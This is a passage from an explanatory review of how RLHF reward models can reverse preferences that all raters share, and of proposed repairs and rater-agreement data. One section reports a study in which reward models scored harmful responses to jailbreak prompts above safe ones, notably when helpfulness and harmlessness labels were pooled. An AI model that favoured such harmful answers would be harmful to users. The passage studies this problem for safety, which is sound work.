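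The theorems above take the features as given. Dong and colleagues ask what happens when the embedding itself becomes more detailed. They measure a reward model's excess loss, which is how far its loss lies above that of a predictor that knows the true share of picks for every pair. They prove that this splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The embedding loss comes from responses that have the same embedding, since a reward model must give them the same score. The agreement cost arises when responses have different embeddings but no set of scores can match the preferences between them, as in a majority cycle.

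In the paper's example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next by two thirds to one third. If the embedding can't distinguish the first response from the third, the picks it reveals average out to an even split. Equal scores fit that split perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero, and the embedding loss is about 0.057 for each pair of different responses. If the embedding distinguishes all three, the embedding loss is zero. But the reward model then has to fit the cycle, and the best it can do is still to give all three the same score. The agreement cost rises to about 0.057 per pair, which leaves the total loss unchanged.

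Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the total:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (L²/2)·C.

Here e is the average squared error in win shares caused by merging responses. C is a weighted frequency of cycles among three randomly drawn responses, counting only cycles in which every majority exceeds one half by at least a chosen margin δ. L is log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). The theorem covers reward models whose predicted splits are no more lopsided than those the embedding reveals. If each finer embedding keeps all the distinctions of the coarser one, e cannot increase and a lower bound on C cannot decrease.

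Dong and colleagues conclude that the largest embedding can be a poor choice. They report supporting results from synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot dialogues. As the embedding grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. But a finer embedding of this kind can't raise the lowest achievable loss on the same data, because the final part of the reward model could ignore the extra detail. The intermediate optimum must therefore come from something else, such as imperfect fitting or a restriction on the scores.

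For unanimous preferences, the tradeoff largely disappears. If everyone prefers a to b but the embedding merges them, they tie, and even a tie violates the Pareto condition. A finer embedding removes such ties. It may also reveal more majority cycles, but these never consist of unanimous preferences alone, so a higher agreement cost doesn't by itself force a reversal. If the embedding distinguishes every response and the final part can assign any score, the guarantee for free scores and balanced comparisons applies again, however many cycles there are.

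Training the embedding together with the scores may not find a good compromise by itself. Dong and colleagues model this training as a series of rounds, each of which makes high-scoring responses more common in the next round's data. They find no guarantee that either the merging error or the frequency of cycles falls from one round to the next. The process can settle only when all responses still in the data have the same score, so the reward model no longer ranks them.

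### Are the counterexamples contrived?

In Ge and colleagues' construction, the two responses in the unanimous pair differ only by what Rawat calls "a vanishing perturbation". The effect on behaviour can be just as small. With ε = 0.01, c scores 0.002 above c′. If a language model was equally likely to produce either response before training, it would afterwards produce c only about 1 percent more often than c′, even with β = 5. A critic could reasonably say that nobody would notice the difference.

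But responses with similar embeddings can differ greatly in quality. In the car example, the full page and the version with an arithmetic mistake share nearly all their words, yet every rater prefers the correct one. Near-duplicates are also common. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, with many variants of each. They add that preferences among variants are often minor and idiosyncratic, so most near-duplicates won't produce a unanimous preference, and the problem arises with those that differ in a small but important way.

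The gap can be larger when the same weights are used for many prompts. Suppose the same two groups of raters compare three responses with the features of a, b and c on each of 1,000 prompts. On one further prompt, they compare a response with features (0, 0) to one with features (−1, 2). Both groups prefer the second response by a full unit on their own scales. The best weights are about (0.265, 0.012), so the second response scores 0.24 below the first. With β = 5, a language model that was equally likely to produce either response would now produce the first more than three times as often as the second.

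Giving these two responses equal scores would lower the loss on their own comparison by about 0.13 but raise the total loss on the other 3,000 comparisons by about 0.7. If there were 50 of the other prompts instead of 1,000, the unanimously preferred response would score higher. If each response's score could be set independently, the other prompts would have no effect. The example depends on having only two features. A real embedding has hundreds or thousands, which makes it easier for training to treat one prompt differently from the rest.

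Another objection is that large groups rarely agree on anything. Hollender and Kraiczy accept this for human raters but point out that the "raters" can also be written principles. In constitutional-style training, people or models judge responses by a short list of principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. With two or three principles, one response will fairly often be better on all of them, and the counterexample needs only two principles with unequal weights. A reward model could then prefer a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

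Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often a reward model reverses unanimous preferences, using rankings collected for the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements meant to help groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 cases, five people ranked four statements. The researchers repeatedly sampled 500 cases, turned each statement into 768 features with a general-purpose text embedding, and fitted a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss. On average, the fitted reward reversed 2.24 percent of the unanimous preferences and 22.7 percent of the preferences held by only a majority.

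The reported percentages imply that all five people agreed on about a quarter of all pairs, and that about 17 of these unanimous preferences were reversed per sample. Another method of choosing the weights reversed only 0.44 percent on the same embeddings, so most of the reversals came from the training loss rather than the features, as in the counterexample of Ge and colleagues.

In a separate simulation, Nasipuri and colleagues drew the features at random instead of placing responses by hand. Bradley–Terry training again violated more unanimous and majority preferences than their methods did, and the difference was larger when the simulated raters disagreed more, as the budget explanation would predict.

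These experiments show that reversals happen without a specially built example, but they don't measure how often reversals occur in the reward models that companies use. Those models are usually far larger, and their training adjusts the embedding to the comparisons, which could prevent many of the reversals seen with a fixed embedding. But a good fit to the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid reversals on prompts no rater has seen. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Measuring the rate directly would require collecting several people's judgments of the same pairs and checking how often a deployed model's scores contradict all of them.

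## Can training be changed so that unanimous preferences survive?

Training can be changed to preserve unanimous preferences about responses that the raters have compared. If some linear reward respects all of the raters' unanimous preferences, a developer can find one by adding those preferences to training as constraints. Unanimous preferences about responses that nobody has rated are harder to protect. Methods that could protect them need either carefully balanced comparisons or a separate reward for each rater.

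### Majority labels hide unanimity

One simple change is to count each pair once, in the direction that most raters prefer. Ge and colleagues show that training then returns the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can produce it. If the weights w match every majority, multiplying w by ever larger numbers pushes the loss towards its lowest possible value. A reward with any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, and that pair adds at least ℓ(0) to the loss, which is 0.69 for the Bradley–Terry loss. The argument works for any loss function ℓ that never decreases as its input grows and has some value below ℓ(0). Since a unanimous preference is also a majority preference, the majority ranking respects it. This fixes the example with a, b, c and their copies, because a linear reward can produce the larger group's ranking.

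The repair can fail when no linear reward matches all the majorities. Ge and colleagues prove this in Theorem 3.7 with nine responses that have four features each. Eight of the responses have a single non-zero feature, which is 1 for p₁ to p₄ and −1 for the other four. The ninth response, z, has the value 1/5 on every feature, and a majority prefers z to each of the others. But z's score is a fifth of the sum of the four weights. Unless all the weights are zero, this is less than the largest weight, ignoring signs. One of the other eight responses has that weight, without its sign, as its score, so it scores above z.

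Ge and colleagues find five raters for each response that a rule could put above z. All five prefer z to that response, and each group of five produces the same majorities. Suppose the rule puts p₁ above z. One rater might rank p₂ first, two might rank p₃ first and two might rank p₄ first, with all five ranking z second. Then z beats p₂ by 4 to 1, p₃ and p₄ by 3 to 2, and p₁ by 5 to 0, but majority labels show only that z wins each comparison. If the rule puts p₂ above z instead, a different five raters with the same majorities all prefer z to p₂. Every linear rule that uses only majority labels therefore violates the Pareto condition for some raters.

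There is no such conflict when each response can have any score. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao and colleagues, 2025) weights the Bradley–Terry loss by majority labels and obtains the Copeland rule, which respects both unanimous preferences and any consistent majority ranking.

Using the size of each majority doesn't solve the problem by itself. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual preferences, counted over all raters and pairs. Ge and colleagues restrict it to rankings that a linear reward can produce, and show that it then violates the Pareto condition too. Reversing a unanimous preference adds one disagreement per rater, but the restricted rule will still do so if that avoids more disagreements on other pairs.

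### Unanimous preferences as constraints

Ge and colleagues' own solution is a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It works as follows.

1. Give each response its Copeland score, the number of majority contests it wins.
2. List every pair on which all raters agree. These preferences become constraints.
3. Take the response with the highest Copeland score, and check whether any linear reward ranks it first while meeting all the constraints. If none does, try the response with the next-highest score, and so on.
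4. Fix the first place, then fill the second and later places in the same way.

Each check is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. It searches for weights such that r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1 whenever a must rank above b. Requiring a gap of 1 doesn't rule out any achievable ranking, because multiplying the weights by a large enough positive number makes every gap at least 1 without changing the order.

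The resulting ranking always meets the Pareto condition, and it matches the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can produce the majority ranking. Ge and colleagues also prove that a response comes first if more than half the raters rank it first, and that the winning response stays first if a rater moves it up in their ranking.

These guarantees depend on Ge and colleagues' earlier assumption that a linear reward can produce each rater's ranking, which ensures that at least one check passes. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that a developer can't test this assumption without collecting complete rankings, and that if no linear reward respects every unanimous preference, the rule can't fill even the first place. The rule itself needs only the unanimous preferences and the winner of each majority vote, which Ge and colleagues suggest estimating from samples. Mistakes in that estimate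 matter because a single careless pick can remove a constraint.

The rule has other drawbacks. Ranking 2,000 responses could require solving about two million linear programs. Merging datasets can also reverse a ranking. Ge and colleagues describe a case where the rule ranks a first and b second for each of two groups of raters, but puts b above a when their data are combined. The rule also determines only an order. Any weights that pass its checks still pass when multiplied by a larger number, so the developer has to choose the scale separately. The scale sets the size of the gaps between scores, which controls how strongly the last training stage favours one response over another.

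A developer can avoid some of these drawbacks by keeping the Bradley–Terry loss and adding only the constraints. Ge and colleagues describe the Pareto restriction as a general tool for rules that don't meet the condition on their own. The problem stays convex because the loss is convex and the constraints are linear. In the example with a, b, c and their copies, everyone prefers c′ to c, so the weight on accuracy must be at least half the weight on length. With ε very small, the best weights move from (0.27, 0) to about (0.21, 0.11), where c′ and c tie, and requiring a small margin would put c′ ahead. The loss on a, b and c rises by less than 0.04 percent.

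Neither version protects unanimous preferences about new responses. Weights of (1, 0.6) rank the six responses exactly as the larger group does, so leximax Copeland could return them. If one new response is one unit shorter and 1.2 units more accurate than another, raters with direction (1, 1) score it 0.2 higher and raters with direction (−1, 0) score it 1 higher, so everyone prefers it. But it scores 0.28 lower under the weights (1, 0.6). The constrained Bradley–Terry weights also reverse this preference.

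### Paying for the constraints with slack

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that a linear reward can respect every unanimous preference. They give each response c an extra number s(c), its slack, and add it to the linear score:

r(c) = w·x(c) + s(c).

Here x(c) is the list of c's features, and w·x(c) is the weighted sum used before. With enough slack, any ranking is possible, so the aim is to use as little as possible. Their linear program minimizes the sum of |s(c)| over all responses, subject to

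w·(x(a) − x(b)) + s(a) − s(b) ≥ η

for every required pair, in which a must rank above b. The margin η is a small positive number, and each weight must lie between −1 and 1. Without that limit, making the weights larger could reduce the slack even though the ranking stayed the same.

The required pairs include all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as possible. If the majority preferences form a cycle, Nasipuri and colleagues order the responses by how many majority votes they lose, fewest first, and drop every majority preference that conflicts with this order. They never drop a unanimous preference because, as with Copeland scores, a response that everyone prefers to another always loses fewer majority votes.

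The earlier example of three responses with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2, shows how slack works. Suppose all raters rank the response with value 1 first, the one with value 2 second and the one with value 0 last. With η = 0.1, the program sets the weight to 0.05 and gives the response with value 1 a slack of 0.15. The corrected scores are 0, 0.2 and 0.1, which match the raters' ranking. Without the slack, the scores are 0, 0.05 and 0.1, and the response with value 1 falls below the one with value 2.

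A developer can calculate slack only for responses that raters have compared, so Nasipuri and colleagues assume that the developer deploys only the linear part, which can score new responses. This linear reward may violate the Pareto condition, even though the corrected reward always meets it.

Minimizing slack also doesn't minimize the number of preferences that the linear part reverses. In one of their examples, four responses have feature values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and a single rater ranks them third, second, fourth and first. With η = 1, the smallest total slack is about 3.03. Reaching that minimum requires a negative weight, which reverses four of the rater's six preferences. A positive weight would reverse only two but needs more slack.

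Nasipuri and colleagues add a penalty for pairs that the linear part gets wrong. For each required pair, they measure how far the linear lead w·(x(a) − x(b)) falls short of η. They minimize total slack plus λ times the sum of these shortfalls, so a larger λ puts more emphasis on the linear part. In the four-response example, λ = 30 gives a positive weight and a total slack of 4.95.

Their second theorem bounds how much slack this can take. With m responses, d features and P required pairs, the total is at most the smaller of

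η·⌊m²/4⌋ + λ·η·P and (η + D√d)·⌊m²/4⌋,

where D is the largest distance between the features of a required pair, and ⌊m²/4⌋ is m²/4 rounded down. The first bound comes from setting every weight to zero and using slack to space the responses η apart. The second doesn't depend on λ, so the total stops growing once λ is large enough. Nasipuri and colleagues also construct examples that need at least half of η·⌊m²/4⌋, in which the features are too similar for the weights to help much. A small total isn't necessarily reassuring, because the developer can shrink the first bound just by choosing a smaller η, which doesn't bring the raters' preferences any closer to linear.

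If a linear reward can satisfy all required pairs with a margin of at least η, the program finds one with no slack, and the deployed reward respects every unanimous preference. Otherwise, this is not guaranteed. Nasipuri and colleagues say that their method loses nothing where leximax Copeland applies, but this holds only for the corrected scores. If the cycle-breaking step ignores the size of each majority, as it does in their proof, the required pairs depend only on which option wins each majority vote, and so does the deployed reward if the solver breaks ties consistently. By Theorem 3.7, the deployed reward must then reverse a unanimous preference for some groups of raters, even though leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality would respect it.

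### What the slack experiments found

The main simulation with random features used 11 raters, 50 responses and 25 features. Nasipuri and colleagues started from a ranking produced by a random linear reward, made the raters depart from it to varying degrees, and repeated each setting 20 times. With η = 0.00001 and λ = 10, the program with the penalty did best at every level of disagreement. In a smaller simulation, the researchers varied λ from 0 to 200. The total shortfall fell steadily, but the percentage of reversed preferences sometimes rose slightly, because the penalty measures the size of shortfalls, not the number of reversals.

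They also tested the programs on the Habermas Machine rankings, called the Machine Deliberation dataset in the paper, using the samples of 500 cases and the 768-feature embeddings described earlier. The table gives the average percentage of preferences that each linear reward reversed, without slack.

| Method | All required pairs | Unanimous preferences | Other majority preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
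| Bradley–Terry training | 17.51 | 2.24 | 22.71 |
| Smallest total slack | 1.59 | 0.65 | 1.91 |
| Slack with penalty | 1.39 | 0.44 | 1.72 |

The fall from 17.51 to 1.39 percent is 16.12 percentage points, or about 92 percent of the original rate, not the "16.12 percent reduction" that Nasipuri and colleagues describe. Majority preferences account for nearly all of the fall, and unanimous preferences for only about 0.5 points.

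The program's advantage on unanimous preferences also did not hold in every setting. Nasipuri and colleagues compressed the embeddings to between 25 and 500 features and repeated the test. The program with the penalty still reversed fewer majority preferences in all eight settings, but Bradley–Terry training reversed fewer unanimous preferences in five of them, including all four that used 500 cases. With 500 features, Bradley–Terry training reversed 3.34 percent of unanimous preferences, compared with 5.07 percent for the program. This is probably because the program treats a 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote as equally important, while the Bradley–Terry loss gives more weight to the 5–0 vote.

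Nasipuri and colleagues measured reversals on the same comparisons they used to choose the weights. Ordering four statements in each of 500 cases means getting about 1,500 adjacent pairs right, and a linear reward with 768 weights has a lot of freedom to fit them. The low rates therefore don't show how well the reward would handle new statements, and handling new statements is the reason for deploying only its linear part.

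The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to Bradley–Terry training. Nasipuri and colleagues limited its weights to between −1 and 1 and stopped the optimizer within 100 steps. The weight limit hardly affects their own programs, which need leads of only 0.00001, but the Bradley–Terry loss needs much larger leads to fit a strong majority. Some of the difference in the table could come from these settings rather than the loss.

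### Balancing the directions of comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual kind of loss and change the data instead. They also ask for more than the constraints above provide. If a rater's preferences are linear, they depend only on the difference between two responses' features, so a rater can prefer one direction of change to its opposite. Hollender and Kraiczy require the learned weights to agree with the raters on every direction that all of them prefer, even if no one compared two responses that differ in that direction.

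Their Theorem 4 gives conditions under which training meets this requirement. The comparisons must cover all directions evenly, the two responses' features must be the same distance apart in every comparison, and every rater must judge every comparison. At least two raters must have different directions. The loss must be convex, never decreasing and bounded below, with a positive slope at zero. The Bradley–Terry loss has all these properties.

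The proof relies on symmetry. With evenly spread comparisons, one rater's share of the loss depends only on the length of the weight vector w and its angle to the rater's own direction. At a fixed length, a smaller angle gives a lower loss. Suppose all raters prefer some direction x, but w points away from it, so that w·x is negative. Adding a little of x to w makes w shorter, so it can then be stretched back to its original length. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, with the right amounts of adding and stretching, the new vector has a smaller angle to every rater's direction. Every rater's share of the loss falls, so the original w can't have minimized the total loss.

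For the Bradley–Terry loss, we can find the direction of the best weights w exactly. When the response a rater chose scores t higher than the other, the loss is log(1 + exp(−t)), which equals −t/2 plus a part that is the same for t and −t. Summed over evenly spread comparisons, the second part depends only on the length of w, so the −t/2 terms alone determine its direction. The best w therefore points along the average of the raters' directions, each scaled to length 1. For the two groups in the example, with shares of 60 and 40 percent, this average is about (0.02, 0.42). These weights give c′ a higher score than c, and also give the higher score to the new response that is shorter and more accurate.

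Hollender and Kraiczy prove that equal lengths are essential. In their example, the comparisons still cover all directions evenly but are slightly longer vertically than horizontally, so their differences form an ellipse when plotted. Slightly more than half of the raters have direction (1, 1), and the rest have almost the opposite direction. The two groups nearly cancel out and agree on only a very narrow range of directions. On a long comparison, a small weight produces a large lead, so training puts less weight on the second, vertical feature than on the first. If the ellipse is 10 percent taller than it is wide, the best weights turn about one degree away from (1, 1), towards the horizontal. If the groups are close enough to opposite, this reverses the few preferences they share.

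The lengths of the feature differences may vary as long as the variation is independent of the direction and the rater. A developer can also remove the variation by dividing each feature difference by its length before calculating the loss, which leaves linear raters' preferences unchanged. Evening out the directions is harder. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for imbalances among the differences, then giving rare directions more weight or collecting more comparisons in them. Their theorem describes an infinite set of comparisons, and they don't establish how many would be enough in practice. With hundreds of features, the number could be very large.

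Whether the comparisons are even also depends on the units the embedding uses for each feature. If the numbers for length in the example were twice as large, and the developer balanced the comparisons again, the best weights would be about (−0.26, 0.54) in the original units. The reward would then favour shorter responses instead of slightly favouring longer ones. Both sets of weights respect every unanimous preference, but an arbitrary choice of units determines whose preference about length the reward follows.

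Even with balanced data, majority preferences can lose. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a flaw. With two groups, following the majority would mean switching from one group's direction to the other's as soon as the second group's share passed 50 percent. In many applications, they note, a compromise may be better.

### Changing the loss or keeping several rewards

Ge and colleagues' result on losses covers only convex ones, so a developer might try a loss that isn't convex. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design losses to imitate particular voting rules. For a rater who picks a over b when a leads by t, their "soft Copeland" loss is

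−tanh(k·(σ(t/τ) − ½)) + (μ/2)·t²,

where k, τ and μ are positive settings. The first term levels off as the lead grows, so training gains little from widening a lead that is already clear. The second term keeps the scores finite. An and colleagues prove that for a single pair, the best lead always favours the response that the majority prefers.

It is less clear that the loss produces Copeland's ranking across many pairs, because the theorem linking it to Copeland concerns the wins implied by the model's own scores, not the raters' majority votes. If μ is close to zero, the first term dominates and training pushes most leads far enough for that term to level off. If all pairs are compared equally often, minimizing the total over them then amounts to minimizing the number of disagreements with individual raters, which is the Kemeny rule. That would fix the example with a, b, c and their copies,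 but Ge and colleagues' result about the Kemeny rule shows that it can't fix every case with linear rewards. An and colleagues list ordinary Bradley–Terry training, majority-based rules and the linear Kemeny rule as all meeting the Pareto condition. The first two do meet it if scores are free and comparisons are balanced, but all three can fail with linear rewards.

Another approach is to learn a set of rewards instead of fitting a single one to everyone's picks, so that groups who disagree don't have to share a reward. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Boldi et al., 2024) proposes a way to do this even if the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group.

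If the developer knows who made each pick, they can protect unanimous preferences by learning a separate reward for each rater and averaging the rewards with positive weights. When every rater's reward scores a above b, the average does too. If each individual reward is accurate, this also holds for responses that nobody has compared, without balanced directions or linear scores. But this method needs many more comparisons from each rater than developers usually collect, and errors in the individual rewards can still cause reversals. The developer must also choose a scale for each reward before averaging, and that choice can determine the result when raters disagree, as multiplying Ana's numbers by 10 did in the car example.

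## Do identical labels show that the raters agree?

The repairs described so far start from a list of preferences that all raters share. A developer has to infer that list from recorded labels, and identical labels are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. With only a few labels, the developer can easily miss a dissenter, or see disagreement where there is none because one rater was careless. Even raters who all prefer the same response may have answered different questions, or may want it for reasons that can't all be right.

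### What a handful of labels can establish

The Pareto condition concerns every rater, but usually only a few of them label each comparison. Suppose a developer picks those few at random. The table gives the chance that their labels all match, depending on what the raters as a whole prefer.

| Labels | Raters split evenly | One in ten dissents, no mistakes | Everyone agrees, 5% of labels are mistakes |
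|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Five matching labels make it unlikely that raters are evenly split. But they are only 1.3 times as likely when everyone agrees as when one rater in ten dissents, so they hardly distinguish the two cases. With twenty labels the ratio is about 3, but mistakes then cause at least one mismatched label for nearly two thirds of the preferences that everyone shares. Even if nobody made mistakes, a developer would need 29 matching labels to conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one rater in ten dissents, and 299 for fewer than one in a hundred.

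A group that agrees completely but mislabels 5 percent of the time produces the same pattern of votes as a group in which 5 percent dissent and nobody errs. A developer who tolerates a few stray labels, for example by treating a 19 to 1 vote as unanimous, may therefore be overriding a real dissenter. Adding raters doesn't solve this, but asking the same people again helps. A real dissenter will usually repeat the dissenting pick, whereas someone who makes independent mistakes 5 percent of the time will make the same one twice in only 1 case in 400. To compare the answers, the developer needs a record of who gave each label, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that developers often combine raters' data anonymously.

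Treating identical labels as proof that all raters agree can also make the repairs fail completely. Suppose a third of the raters rank three responses a, b, c, another third b, c, a, and the rest c, a, b. Two thirds then prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. If each pair goes to a separate, randomly chosen panel of three raters, all three panels will unanimously side with the majority about 2.6 percent of the time. A developer who turned these votes into constraints would then need scores that put a above b, b above c and c above a, which is impossible.

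### How often raters agree in recent datasets

Many public datasets have too few labels per comparison to show whether raters are unanimous. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two independent judgments of each response, which ruled out many open datasets. In the original version of one dataset it discusses, most comparisons have only one labeller.

Some recent studies use larger panels. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had panels of five experts compare pairs of Chinese paintings on composition, brushwork and three other qualities, with ties allowed. They turned each expert's picks into a ranking and measured agreement on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement averaged 0.795, compared with 0.697 when the same experts rated each painting separately. Experts can reach such a score and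 still split on many pairs. In the Habermas Machine rankings that Nasipuri and colleagues used, all five people agreed on only about a quarter of pairs. That is still more agreement than chance would produce, since five people picking at random between two options would all agree 6 percent of the time.

Vote counts don't show how many preferences are truly unanimous. Five raters may share a preference but split 4 to 1 because one of them made a mistake, and when five raters give the same answer, a sixth might have disagreed.

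For chatbot responses, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found opposing preferences in 24 percent of comparisons in HelpSteer2, a dataset with three to five raters per comparison. The other 76 percent weren't all unanimous, because the count left out disagreements in which nobody felt strongly. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 labels for each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a metaphor or a motto. If one in ten potential raters disagreed with the rest, a sample of 25 would miss all of them only 7 percent of the time. Disagreement was common, and on some pairs the labels were spread almost evenly over all the options.

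Other datasets show high agreement partly because their developers removed disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of more than 40,000 comparisons, each given three to five labels on a scale from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. The developers kept the three labels that agreed most closely and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart. If raters used only the middle strength, "better", any five labels would include three identical ones, so every comparison with five labels would look unanimous. The dataset's agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, measures agreement only among the labels that remained.

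*HPSv3* (2025), a model that scores generated images, had 9 to 19 raters per pair and trained only on pairs with more than 95 percent "inter-annotator confidence". If this means the share of raters who agreed, only unanimous pairs could pass, since even one dissenter among 19 lowers the share to 94.7 percent. The raters also had to pass a test by matching professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Raters for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), which compares long reports written by AI systems, had to pass a similar test. Its guidelines describe the aim as a common understanding of the criteria, not a common taste. Whether such a test selects for understanding or taste, agreement among people who passed it is poor evidence about anyone who would have failed it.

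### Raters may have answered different questions

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's pick but isn't in the reward model's input. In their example, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. If 80 percent of users were in this high-income group and the other 20 percent wanted the information, a random panel of five would consist entirely of high-income users 33 percent of the time, and all five would label the answer without the grant as better.

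The instructions that raters follow are also hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then gave each model pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one.

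| Comparisons used in training | Harmful response scored higher | Correct on helpfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness alone nearly always scored the safe response higher, but it did no better than chance at picking the more helpful response. A model trained on both halves of the data scored the harmful response higher a quarter of the time.

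The researchers also tried distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores. A response that does well on one question and badly on the other gets a wide range. The method detected the mixture. With both halves pooled, the response itself accounted for 53 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 89 percent for helpfulness alone and 77 percent for harmlessness alone. In one version, judging each response by the low end of its range cut the rate of harmful choices to 13.4 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent. These figures describe the reward models' choices, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained with them.

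Hidden context can make people who agree look as if they disagree. If everyone thinks one response is more helpful and the other safer, the half of the raters judging helpfulness and the half judging safety will give conflicting labels, although nobody disagrees about either question. Hidden context can also produce matching labels that don't reflect what people want overall. Five raters whose instructions mention only helpfulness might all pick a clear answer to a dangerous question over a refusal. If a developer then made that preference a constraint, as in the repairs above, the reward model would have to score the dangerous answer higher. The developer couldn't detect this problem from the range of scores if all the raters had the same incomplete instructions.

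Some later work addresses the problem by learning several rewards, as in the method by Boldi and colleagues mentioned earlier. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether some labels express preferences at all. Drawing on decades of survey research, they argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Raters may also understand the same instruction differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical.

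When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent raters from two feedback datasets, the majority's judgment of harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Part of this change may have occurred because the dropped raters also had different values from those who remained. The result also concerns majorities, which flip more easily than unanimous votes. The researchers recommend repeating questions and varying their wording and order to find unstable answers, but they point out that these checks miss a rater who consistently answers the wrong question.

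### When both responses are acceptable

Raters who would be happy with either response still have to pick one if the form has no option for a tie. If they all pick the shorter one, their labels match even though none of them minds which response the chatbot gives.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how often people accept more than one response to a prompt. Three AI models each answered 107 prompts on topics from Malaysian online discussions, such as language policy and religion. Three of the study's 20 Malaysian participants judged each prompt's three responses, marking each one as acceptable or not and giving a short reason. They could accept any number. On 85 prompts (79 percent), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. On 23 prompts, all three participants accepted the same two or more responses.

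Chua and colleagues argue that forced choices can create the agreement they seem to measure, but their study doesn't test this because nobody in it had to choose. Participants accepted 65 percent of all responses. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support, close to the observed 79 percent. The same calculation gives 18 percent of prompts with several unanimously accepted responses, close to the observed 21.5 percent. So the result mostly reflects how readily people accepted responses, not a pattern in which ones they accepted. Someone can also find two responses acceptable and still clearly prefer one.

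The study supports letting raters say they have no preference. Zhao and colleagues allowed ties, while the guidelines for the research reports forbade them, and the scale in HelpSteer3-Preference has no option between "slightly better" for one response and "slightly better" for the other. Without a tie option, a developer can't tell a weak shared habit from a preference that deserves a constraint.

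Other raters may be unable to compare two responses, which is different from finding them equally good. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study groups whose members sometimes reserve judgment. They propose a condition called Pareto\*, under which the group shouldn't judge a to be at least as good as b if none of its members do. This would apply when some raters prefer b and the rest can't decide. A weaker condition they consider, Non-Reversal, only forbids ranking a level with or above b when everyone prefers b, so a group that can reserve judgment may leave the two unranked.

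A reward model scores every response, so it can't leave any pair uncompared. For a reward model, Non-Reversal is therefore the same as the ordinary Pareto condition. Pareto\* can be impossible to satisfy. If no rater can compare a and b, Pareto\* rules out both scoring a at least as high as b and scoring b at least as high as a, but at least one of these must hold for any two scores.

### Agreement that rests on opposite beliefs

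Even if the labels are accurate and everyone has a clear preference, the raters may agree only because they disagree about the facts. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity.

Suppose an option's effects depend on an uncertain event s. Rater 1 gains 1 if s happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. For rater 2 it is the other way round. The alternative changes nothing for either of them. Rater 1 thinks s has probability 0.9 and so expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Rater 2 thinks s has probability 0.1 and also expects to gain 0.8, so both prefer the option. But if they agreed on any probability p for s, rater 1 would expect to gain 2p − 1 and rater 2 would expect to gain 1 − 2p. These add up to zero, so they can't both be positive.

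If two neighbours in a legal dispute are each 90 percent sure of winning, both may prefer a response that tells them to go to court over one that tells them to settle, even though one of them is bound to lose.

Raters with nothing personally at stake can also agree in this way. Suppose one rater cares only about economic growth and believes a policy will raise growth but widen inequality. Another cares only about equality and believes the policy will reduce inequality but slow growth. Both prefer a response that recommends the policy. If either convinced the other about the policy's effects, they would disagree about whether to adopt it.

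### Should a rule still honour such agreement?

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler argue that a group need not follow a unanimous choice that depends on contradictory beliefs. They apply the Pareto condition only to choices whose outcomes depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. They show that if the group and its members maximize expected utility, then under some technical assumptions this condition makes the group's probabilities a weighted average of its members' probabilities and its utility a weighted sum of theirs. With equal weights, s in the example gets probability 0.5 and the option is worth the same as the alternative. But the weighted sum needs a scale for each person's utility, which the raters' picks don't supply.

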